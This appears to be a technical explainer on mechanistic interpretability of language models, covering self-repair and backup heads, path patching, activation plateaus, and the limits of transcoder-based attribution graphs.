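The line also predicted contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which the researchers had left out of the fit. It explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Because both doses lie between fitted ones, this result shows that the response is smooth but doesn't establish that it is linear. A quadratic curve fit the new measurements better, with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, and Ahmad and colleagues don't claim that it is linear there.

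They also compared the weights that write the core's signal with the weights through which each later direction reads the residual stream. In all four models, directions with more closely aligned weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, alignment cannot predict a slope's sign, and it correlates with a direction's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with its slope. The same directions also responded in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create the response.

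To test a different task, they changed the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Ten heads in the published circuit, including head 10.7, come late enough to respond. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes:

| Head | Role | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
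| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Two other backup heads hardly responded. The second negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it depends on head 10.7 as well as on the name movers. When the researchers added head 10.7 to the core, the curve became nearly straight.

### Does a negative slope mean opposition?

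Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of an influence already active in the intact model. This agrees with copy suppression in head 10.7, which lowers the score of the name that the name movers predict, and lowers it less when their signal weakens.

The conclusion is less clear for the backup heads. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the core's signal falls. The head need not have opposed the right answer in the intact model, because its contribution there is $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$, which can be zero or positive even when $\gamma_r$ is negative.

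Their own measurements include such a case, another counterweight in Mistral-7B with $\text{own}_r = 0.095$ and $\gamma_r = -0.093$. The line gives it a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 when the core's signal is removed and 0.188 when the signal is reversed. This resembles a backup that takes over in proportion to the lost signal.

McDougall and colleagues' results suggest that, in the intact model, the name movers already reduce the backup name movers' attention to the name. The backup heads need not write against the name themselves. Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured, but "fixed opposition" describes head 10.7 better than it describes the backup heads.

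The size of the compensation also varies a lot between models. With the core at a dose of −1, Ahmad and colleagues overrode one prominent counterweight in Gemma-2-9B and one in Llama-3-8B. On true statements, this removed 31% of the right answer's remaining lead in Gemma but 1.7% in Llama. A linear response in one direction doesn't establish whether that direction accounts for most of the model's self-repair.

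### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, while Rushing and Nanda's figure is around 30%. The two percentages measure different things. Rushing and Nanda compared normalisation's effect on the whole logit with the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues compared normalisation's effect on one later neuron's contribution with the total change in that contribution.

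A scale ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, which is large next to a head's direct effect of 0.5. On true statements, the Gemma neuron's intact contribution is −1.42. The same ratio would change this by only −0.03, making the neuron's opposition slightly stronger. At a dose of −1, its contribution instead rose by 1.89 to 0.47. Normalisation multiplies by a positive number, so it cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one.

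The interventions also differ. If $h$ is the residual stream, $\omega$ the direction that the core neuron writes and $\delta$ the change in its activation, the new squared length is

$$\|h + \delta\omega\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\delta\,(h \cdot \omega) + \delta^2\|\omega\|^2$$

Removing an output that points along the stream makes the middle term negative, so the stream usually becomes shorter. Swapping in the opposite class's signal also makes the middle term negative, but the last term grows with the square of the swap's size and eventually makes the stream longer. At the most extreme dose, normalisation reduced contributions by 11% on true statements in Qwen2.5-7B.

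The low figure therefore doesn't apply to zero or mean ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues say that experiments that use those methods still need to control for normalisation. They checked one prominent neuron in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model.

### Separating fixed opposition from a backup that switches on

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out backups that barely respond to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation. Finding such a backup would contradict their account in that setting. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backup components as dormant until the ablation.

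A suitable experiment would remove the signal in small steps and record the candidate's contribution each time. Suppose three components, with invented values, each gain 1.0 by the time the signal is gone:

| Dose | Fixed opposition | Proportional backup | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An ablation that compares only the first and last rows shows the same gain for all three. The contribution at a dose of 1 distinguishes the fixed opposition from the two backups, and the result at 0.5 distinguishes the backups from each other. A real model would require more doses close to 1, because a backup might switch on after losing only a little of the signal.

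Examining individual prompts also matters. Suppose a backup switches on suddenly, but at a different dose on each prompt. If those doses are spread evenly between 1 and 0, its average contribution rises in a straight line, even though its response isn't proportional on any single prompt. Ahmad and colleagues tested their line on averages over hundreds of pairs, so a good fit could still be consistent with sudden switches on individual prompts.

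The candidates should include components chosen because they responded to an ablation, even if their weights have no obvious meaning. Choosing only directions that write truth-related words, as Ahmad and colleagues did, could miss the backups that the experiment is meant to find. The researcher should then repeat the measurements on new prompts, since a component's large response on the prompts used to select it may be partly due to chance. Holding the last normalisation at its original value would prevent rescaling from looking like a response. The researcher would also need to test other tasks, because the evidence so far comes from true-or-false judgements and one circuit in GPT-2 small.

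## How can a change reach later layers and leave the output the same?

Ablating component A can leave the output unchanged even when it changes a later component B, and ablating B changes the output. Mueller explains why with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life. But without the boulder the hiker would have lived anyway, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

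The boulder has two effects that offset each other: it puts the hiker in danger, and it prompts the duck that avoids the danger.

### Two paths that cancel

The same thing can happen in a network. In this invented example, A writes a feature to the residual stream and two later heads, B and D, read it. B raises the logit difference by 3, D lowers it by 3, and the rest of the model contributes 2.

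| Ablated | B adds | D adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Ablating A changes both heads, B and D, but not the output, because their effects cancel. These effects are real, so the result isn't an error in a gradient estimate. It isn't erasure either, because B and D respond only to A, so removing B leaves D's −3 in place.

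The effects may cancel only on the prompts in the experiment. If D reads the feature only in questions, ablating A lowers the logit difference by 3 in every statement. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) warn in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that paths that cancel on one set of prompts may not cancel on a wider one.

### When dependence carries through

Mueller takes two sets of conditions from Halpern, either of which guarantees that the output depends on A. One set compares two values of A, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

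1. $A = a_1$ makes $B = b_1$, and $A = a_2$ makes $B = b_2$.
2. $B = b_1$ is enough to make the output $c_1$.
3. $A = a_2$ and $B = b_2$ together make the output $c_2$.
4. $c_1$ and $c_2$ are different.

The hiker's story fails the last condition, because the hiker survives with or without the boulder. The network example fails condition 2, because the output depends on D as well as B.

The other set requires that A can put B into every state B can take, and that every path from A to the output runs through B.

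Mueller expects neither set to hold for most neurons or heads. Many components feed into B, so A alone rarely determines its value. Too many routes also bypass B. Two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons each, contain about 9.4 million routes that pass through one neuron in each layer, and the number grows exponentially with depth.

The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, and Mueller suggests that dependence would carry through it. But a bottleneck isn't enough to guarantee this when A is a single component. In the example above, A changes the stream and the output depends on the stream, yet A has no effect on the output. A can move the stream along only a few directions, so it can't put B, here the stream, into every state, as required.

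Mueller points out that A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, while A's own effect on the output is tiny. Measuring how large each effect is, instead of only whether it exists, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### Path patching

To find cancelling paths, a researcher has to change what A sends to one reader and leave the other readers alone. The version of path patching that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small does this. To test the path from A to B:

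1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt that lacks the feature, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with A set to its value from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. The MLP layers and normalisation still respond. Record the value B would have computed from this input, but keep B itself frozen.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, with A back to normal and B set to the recorded value. Let everything after B respond, and measure the logit difference.

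In the invented example, the logit difference falls from 2 to −1. Testing the path from A to D raises it from 2 to 5. An ordinary ablation of A would have shown only the sum of these two changes, which is zero. In GPT-2 small, 36 later heads could read the output of a head in layer 8, so testing them one by one is practical.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a running sum:

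$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path to the output. They give each occurrence its own copy:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Replacing only $x_3$ with a different input tests the path that runs through both layers. Suppose $f_0(x) = 3x$ and $f_1(z) = -z$. The output is then 0 for every input, so the network seems to ignore $x$. But if the input is 1 and we set only $x_3$ to 0, the output rises to 3. Setting only $x_1$ to 0 lowers it to −3. (The second layer is erasing the first here, so path patching can reveal erasure too.)

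Researchers tested the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. In that account, each input to an induction head arrives through a single chain, with a previous-token head supplying the key. The researchers kept those paths intact and fed the others text from unrelated documents. The textbook paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction errors. Adding further paths, including some for a separate tendency to repeat earlier words, raised this to 73.5%. A signal can take many routes through even two layers, so it is risky to infer an effect on the output from one known chain.

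Path patching can miss a cancellation if the researcher patches both paths together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same replacement input for every path they consider unimportant. In the first example, this would change B and D together and leave the logit difference at 2, so both paths would look unimportant. Patching the paths separately or drawing a different replacement input for each would avoid this.

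### Activation plateaus

A change can also disappear, without anything cancelling it, when a neuron's input stays below its threshold. Suppose a neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 6. If ablating A lowers that input from 5 to 4, the neuron still outputs zero, although it matters on prompts where its input is 9.

Whole networks seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts. They rotated each activation in a random direction without changing its length, then ran the remaining layers. The KL divergence from the normal output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its length.

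They call this flat region an activation plateau. KL divergence always starts with zero slope, but the plateau was missing when they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They also saw this difference between real and artificial activations when they measured the distance between late-layer activations instead of KL divergence.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token, and patched in a blend of the two. They then measured how far the final activation $F$ had moved:

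$$d(\alpha) = \big\|F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big)\big\|$$

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate.

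Janiak and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models showed an almost straight line. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama but not for Gemma, although a 2026 study measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

A plateau could explain why ablating one weak feature has no effect. It could also make two unrelated features look redundant, if removing either one leaves the activation on the plateau but removing both moves it off.

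### Are plateaus a form of error correction?

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing the prediction that a random change should have little effect if features are in superposition. Such features have overlapping directions, so each active feature produces weak false signals along others. A model that computes with them needs some way to suppress weak signals and keep strong ones. This would also suppress a random change, because the change is spread thinly over many features.

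The theory also predicts that a change concentrated on a few features will leave the plateau sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another real activation had an effect sooner than moving in a random direction. But they later lost confidence in this result because of Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Lee explains that the directions in the original comparison involved subtracting the starting activation, and a fairer baseline accounted for much of the difference.

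Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a better test. They pushed activations along two candidate feature directions, separately and in mixtures, and recorded when the downstream change crossed a threshold. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the push along each direction, as a fraction of the push that crosses the threshold alone. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

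$$r_1^{\,p} + r_2^{\,p} = 1$$

If $p$ is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If $p$ is larger, a mixture of the two directions needs a bigger push than either direction alone. Error correction for individual features would produce this second pattern.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.19 for SAE latents. It was between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control direction. The average $p$ for directions from contrasting prompts was also above 2 in five other models.

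The effect is consistent but small. An equal mixture crosses the threshold when each part reaches 71% of its solo value with $p = 2$, and 74% with $p = 2.3$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real features, which would lower $p$. In a toy model with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features. They also have preliminary results that some directions with a high $p$ don't behave like features.

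Plateaus alone are weaker evidence for this theory, because other explanations predict them too. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that superposition isn't needed to explain plateaus. A model that answers well must treat trivially different inputs alike, so small changes to its ordinary activations should have little effect anyway. The reply was that some kind of error correction still seems necessary, but it may not be the kind that superposition predicts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that later layers might return unusual activations to the region where normal ones lie, without treating any feature direction specially.

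The most recent study, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), favours this broader kind of correction. The researchers measured where a group of layers pushes neighbouring activations apart and where it draws them together, using Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real activations lay in regions of low expansion, which the researchers call basins, and a zone of high expansion usually separated one real activation from another. Artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share a single basin. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their length began to grow at the rate typical of real ones, which the researchers interpret as correction. This change shows that the activations came to behave more normally, but not that the layers had restored any particular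 information.

To test whether the basins affect behaviour, they steered Llama 3.1 8B to continue English text in Chinese. Choosing a separate strength for each activation, so that the activation landed in the neighbouring basin, worked better than the best single strength. On web text from outside Wikipedia, it raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%. This modest gain suggests that crossing a boundary matters more than the distance moved.

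In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE latents lacked the plateaus that real activations have. Ablating a latent could therefore have a larger effect in a reconstructed activation than in the original.

A researcher can look for a plateau, whatever its cause, by increasing the change in small steps. A flat response followed by a jump suggests a threshold. As in steering, the feature's value should stay within the range it takes on ordinary prompts.

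### Measuring a nearby target

A change that never reaches the output may still be easy to see closer to its source. In the example with two heads, measuring B's contribution instead of the logit difference would show a drop of 3 when A is ablated.

Mueller tried this on a circuit from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues had used SAE latents to trace how the model continues a numbered list, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit contained a layer 3 attention latent that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier latent fed into it, so the circuit couldn't explain how the model recognises a sequence.

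Mueller reran the search with that latent's activation as the target instead of the difference between two output logits. The new graph contained a chain that the original lacked. In this chain, latents in layer 0 detected particular numbers, latents in layer 1 detected series of numbers in any order, and latents in layer 2 detected increasing series. Another chain started with latents for all commas and narrowed to commas and items in lists of numbers. The graph also suggested that the layer 3 latent responds mainly to numbers, rather than to all kinds of sequences.

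This is one latent in a very small model, and Mueller labelled the other latents by hand. The comparison also doesn't show why the original search left them out. Their effects on the output might have cancelled out or been too small to pass the threshold.

The drawback is a much larger graph. If every latent had ten important inputs in the layer before it, tracing one latent back through three layers could add as many as 1,110 others. Many would be of little interest. Mueller's graph included latents for numbers inside a particular citation format, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model continues a sequence. Mueller recommends using more varied prompts to filter out such latents, and keeping the latents that most simplify the explanation.

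How much of the local graph to keep depends on its purpose. Editing or pruning a model may require only the components that change the output, while predicting how it will behave on new inputs also requires some of the earlier steps. In either case, Mueller advises reading each connection as a claim about only the two components it links. Showing that A changes B and that B changes the output is not evidence that A changes the output, so that effect has to be measured directly.

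## Why can an attribution graph show a feature with no outgoing connections?

An attribution graph maps how latents affect each other and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic researchers described the current method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). Sometimes a latent that looks relevant has no outgoing connections in the graph. The model may not be using it, or its effect may be one of several kinds that the method leaves out.

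### How the graph is built

The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a transcoder. A transcoder has latents like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the latent activations at layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

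$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

The replacement is far from perfect. With the largest transcoder in place of every MLP, the 18-layer model's top prediction stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt more exactly, the researchers build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model and save its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which each normalisation divides.
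2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, the difference between the real output and the prediction.
3. Hold the attention weights, the normalisation and the error terms at their saved values.

This model reproduces the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on that one input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

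The only non-linear step left is each latent's activation threshold. The direct connection from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is therefore a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, excluding paths through other latents. The connections into $t$ sum to the input that must exceed $t$'s threshold for $t$ to activate. Besides active latents, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely outputs.

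Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each connection and scale the connections into each node to add up to one. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled connections, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning the graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 connections.

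### Effects on where a head attends

A latent can affect an attention head by supplying what the head copies or by changing where the head attends. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph includes only the first effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the last token splits its attention between "Sally" and one other token. A latent for "follows the word Aunt" raises the attention score of "Sally" by 4, and without it the two scores would be equal. The head copies a different latent, the one for the name itself, which would add 5 to the logit of "Sally" if the head attended only to "Sally".

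| Intervention | Attention to "Sally" | Added to the logit of "Sally" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| Remove "follows Aunt", attention frozen | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| Remove "follows Aunt", attention free | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The graph connects the name latent to the output with a strength of 4.9. It shows no connection from the "follows Aunt" latent to the output, although removing that latent halves the head's contribution.

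Ameisen and colleagues found this problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connected "Sally" latents directly to the answer "Sally" but didn't show why the model had attended to that token. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents on option B. It omitted the step in which the model identified the right option, although interventions showed that three "correct answer" latents were crucial.

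The same difficulty would arise in the Mary and John circuit. A latent that marked the position of the repeated name and affected only the name movers' queries would have no connection to the output "Mary".

### Attributing attention to pairs of latents

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this case. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the query position, $x_q$, and at the key position, $x_k$. An SAE can split both into latents, with activations $z_i$ and $z'_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$:

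$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms with the SAE's constant and error}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of latents. In the example above, the 4 points of attention score would appear in the term that pairs the "follows Aunt" latent with some latent at the last token.

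The researchers also need to know which heads carried each connection in the graph. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents, so they put an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each connection then crosses only one attention layer, so they can calculate each head's share. However, connections through MLPs are no longer linear, so those connections may describe only the prompt being studied.

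For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers selected 3–10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from those heads' keys at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect by changing less than half as many heads. They suspect that without this freezing, other heads compensate by attending to "Sally", as in the Hydra effect.

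The method also explained how Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow. In the graphs for a yellow and a red banana, the latents that led to "Yes" or "No" both received strong input from "banana", and the input latents didn't clearly explain the different answers. The answer depended on which attention heads attended to "banana". One group did so when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. The colour latents determined the answer by affecting those heads' queries, an effect the original method would have missed. Strengthening a "red" latent and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

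Some of the explanation is still missing. A pair of latents helps explain a token's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens. In the invented example, a token with a score of 4 gets nearly all the attention if the other token scores 0, but only half if both score 4. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other scores but have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also leave out the effect of word order on attention, which probably matters when a text contains several names. In the multiple-choice example, they confirmed that heads attend to "correct answer" latents, but error nodes hid how information from other tokens produced those latents.

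Another difficulty is that many heads may carry the same connection. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to attend to fewer tokens. On ten graphs, ordinary GPT-2 needed 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse version to account for 90% of the attribution. The sparse version's circuits are easier to read, but the extra training may have made them different from the original model's.

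*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the attention layers with a larger set of sparse units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with these units as nodes alongside the transcoder latents.

### Error nodes, inactive latents and pruning

Error nodes can affect later nodes but have no incoming connections. If a latent changes something in an MLP that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, the latent's effect ends up in the error node, and the graph shows no connection between the two. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Haiku refused a prompt with scrambled spelling that asked for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents.

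A graph's replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes and is unexplained. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer, so even the better graph left 39% of the influence unexplained.

A higher replacement score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate transcoder. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the transcoder type with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to its larger number of active latents (452 per token, compared with 360), which gave the graph more paths.

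A latent can also have no outgoing connections in the graph because it keeps another latent inactive. Suppose a "can't answer" latent receives −5 from a "known person" latent and 3 from all other inputs. Its total input is −2, so it stays inactive. The graph contains only active latents, so it leaves out both the "can't answer" latent and the connection that suppressed it. Removing the "known person" latent would activate the "can't answer" latent and could change the answer.

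Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit like this in Haiku by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining the latents that were active for either one. They can add inactive latents to a graph, but they first have to guess which of tens of millions of latents matter.

Pruning can remove real connections from the graph. Suppose latent A has 50 connections that each carry 0.01% of the influence on the output, and latent B has one that carries 0.3%. A has more total influence (0.5%), so it ranks above B when the researchers choose which nodes to keep. But when they choose which connections to keep, B's single connection ranks far above each of A's. A may therefore stay in the graph but lose all its connections.

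Pruning less aggressively can test whether pruning removed a feature's outgoing connections. For one acronym prompt, keeping the nodes that account for 95% of the influence, rather than 80%, increased their number from 55 to 236. On long prompts, the researchers sometimes save computation by tracing connections only into the most influential nodes. A feature could then appear to lead nowhere because nobody calculated the connections into the nodes that read from it.

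### Does the transcoder copy the model's mechanism?

Even with no reconstruction error, a transcoder may reach the right output in a different way from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a two-layer network built by hand. The network takes four inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

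A cross-layer transcoder perfectly reproduced the outputs of both layers of a network without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would omit the network's second step, even though removing the neuron responsible for that step breaks the network. Transcoders trained separately on each layer did learn the step.

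Training encourages the shortcut because it penalises active latents but adds only a small penalty when one latent writes to more layers. Writing equally strongly to $N$ layers multiplies the relevant part of the penalty by about $\sqrt{N}$, while using a separate latent in each layer multiplies it by $N$.

The researchers found a possible real case in Gemma-2-2B, which had memorised a standard software licence and correctly predicted the word "sell" in a list of verbs. Separate transcoders contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Applying negative steering to these latents changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer graph.

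This is weaker evidence than the toy network result because nobody knows which steps Gemma uses. The researchers acknowledge that the extra step may be an artifact of the separate transcoders. A commenter also objected that the cross-layer transcoder might have missed one latent. A lookup table is also much easier to learn for the toy network's 16 possible inputs than for ordinary text.

Separate transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to copy a network that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for that point, even though the network treated that point like any other. Olah removed the latent by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input.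 He describes this result as very preliminary.

The Jacobian matters because a connection in the graph is meant to describe how one part of the model responds to another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 published transcoders and found many latents that closely match single MLP neurons. In late layers of most of these transcoders, such latents account for about half or more of all activations. In Gemma 3 4B, where the researchers compared these latents with the rest, the neuron-like latents matched the MLP's Jacobian much better.

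Retraining a transcoder can change many of its latents. In one transcoder with about 32,000 latents, only 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. If a latent has no connections in one graph, building another graph with a different transcoder is therefore a useful check. A latent that disappears may be a product of the first transcoder's training, but it may also represent a real feature that the second transcoder divides up differently.

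### Checking a graph in the original model

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original on the unaltered prompt, so that match is not evidence that the graph is right. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in it in the original model, on 20 prompts, and measured how later latents responded. The rank correlation between these responses and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72.

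They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. A long chain in a graph is therefore less reliable than a short one.

These intervention tests can't detect a missing effect on attention, because attention was frozen in the original model too. Direct connections are also almost certain to pass, since the graph and the intervention use the same fixed weights. The tests are most useful for checking whether a change continues to have the predicted effects further along the chain.

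Some of those effects didn't fit a simple reading of the graph. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had a separate path for the last digits. When the researchers reversed the latents for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for the 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

In another test, the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym with "DAG". Reversing a latent that promotes "A" as the second letter had little effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value changed the output. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one latent holds only part of the mechanism and that its effect is indirect. They often had to use negative values because setting latents to zero barely changed the prediction. As with steering, an effect produced by a negative value doesn't establish how much the model normally relies on the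 latent.

For a latent with no outgoing connections, a useful test is to ablate it twice in the original model, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to respond:

- If the output changes only when attention is free, the latent probably acts by changing where heads attend.
- If the output changes only when attention is frozen, heads may normally compensate by attending elsewhere.
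- If it changes both times, the graph is probably missing a connection. Latents that become active after the ablation would point to inhibition, and a less heavily pruned graph could reveal many small connections. If neither explains the change, the effect may pass through an error node.

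## How can backup components be found?

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing the name movers and then measuring every other head again. An attribution graph or gradient estimate from the intact model might have missed these heads, because a backup that does nothing until another component fails can look like one that never does anything.

### Why the intact model may give no clue

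Gong and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Let $q$ be 1 while the main component is present and 0 once a researcher has removed it. A backup has activation $a_b$, an irrelevant component has activation $a_n$, and both activations equal 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the set of logit changes that the main component normally supplies. While $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does.

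| Measurement | Backup | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it after the main component | $w$ | 0 |

Any score built from the first three rows must rank the two components equally, however accurate its measurements are.

Real models may not meet the proof's conditions. The eight documented backups in GPT-2 small aren't perfectly dormant. Together they add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backups respond to the name movers even before any ablation. The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time. A head's attention pattern, or a correlation between its activity and another head's, may still reveal a backup.

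### The arithmetic of joint ablations

Suppose that removing head A lowers the logit difference by 0.1, removing head B also lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 2.0. The interaction is the part of the joint loss that the separate losses don't explain:

$$2.0 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 1.8$$

Removing A first gives the same number. B's effect is then $2.0 - 0.1 = 1.9$, which is 1.8 more than in the intact model.

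Pairs are not always enough. If any one of three heads can do the whole job, removing one or two of them costs nothing, and removing all three might cost 2.0. Every pair then has an interaction of zero, and the entire loss belongs to the set of three. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the loss from ablating any set $C$ as

$$L(C) = \sum_{M \in C} L(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

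where $L(M)$ is the loss from ablating component $M$ alone and $I(T)$ is the interaction of the whole group $T$. For the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit, the two sums have about 67 million terms.

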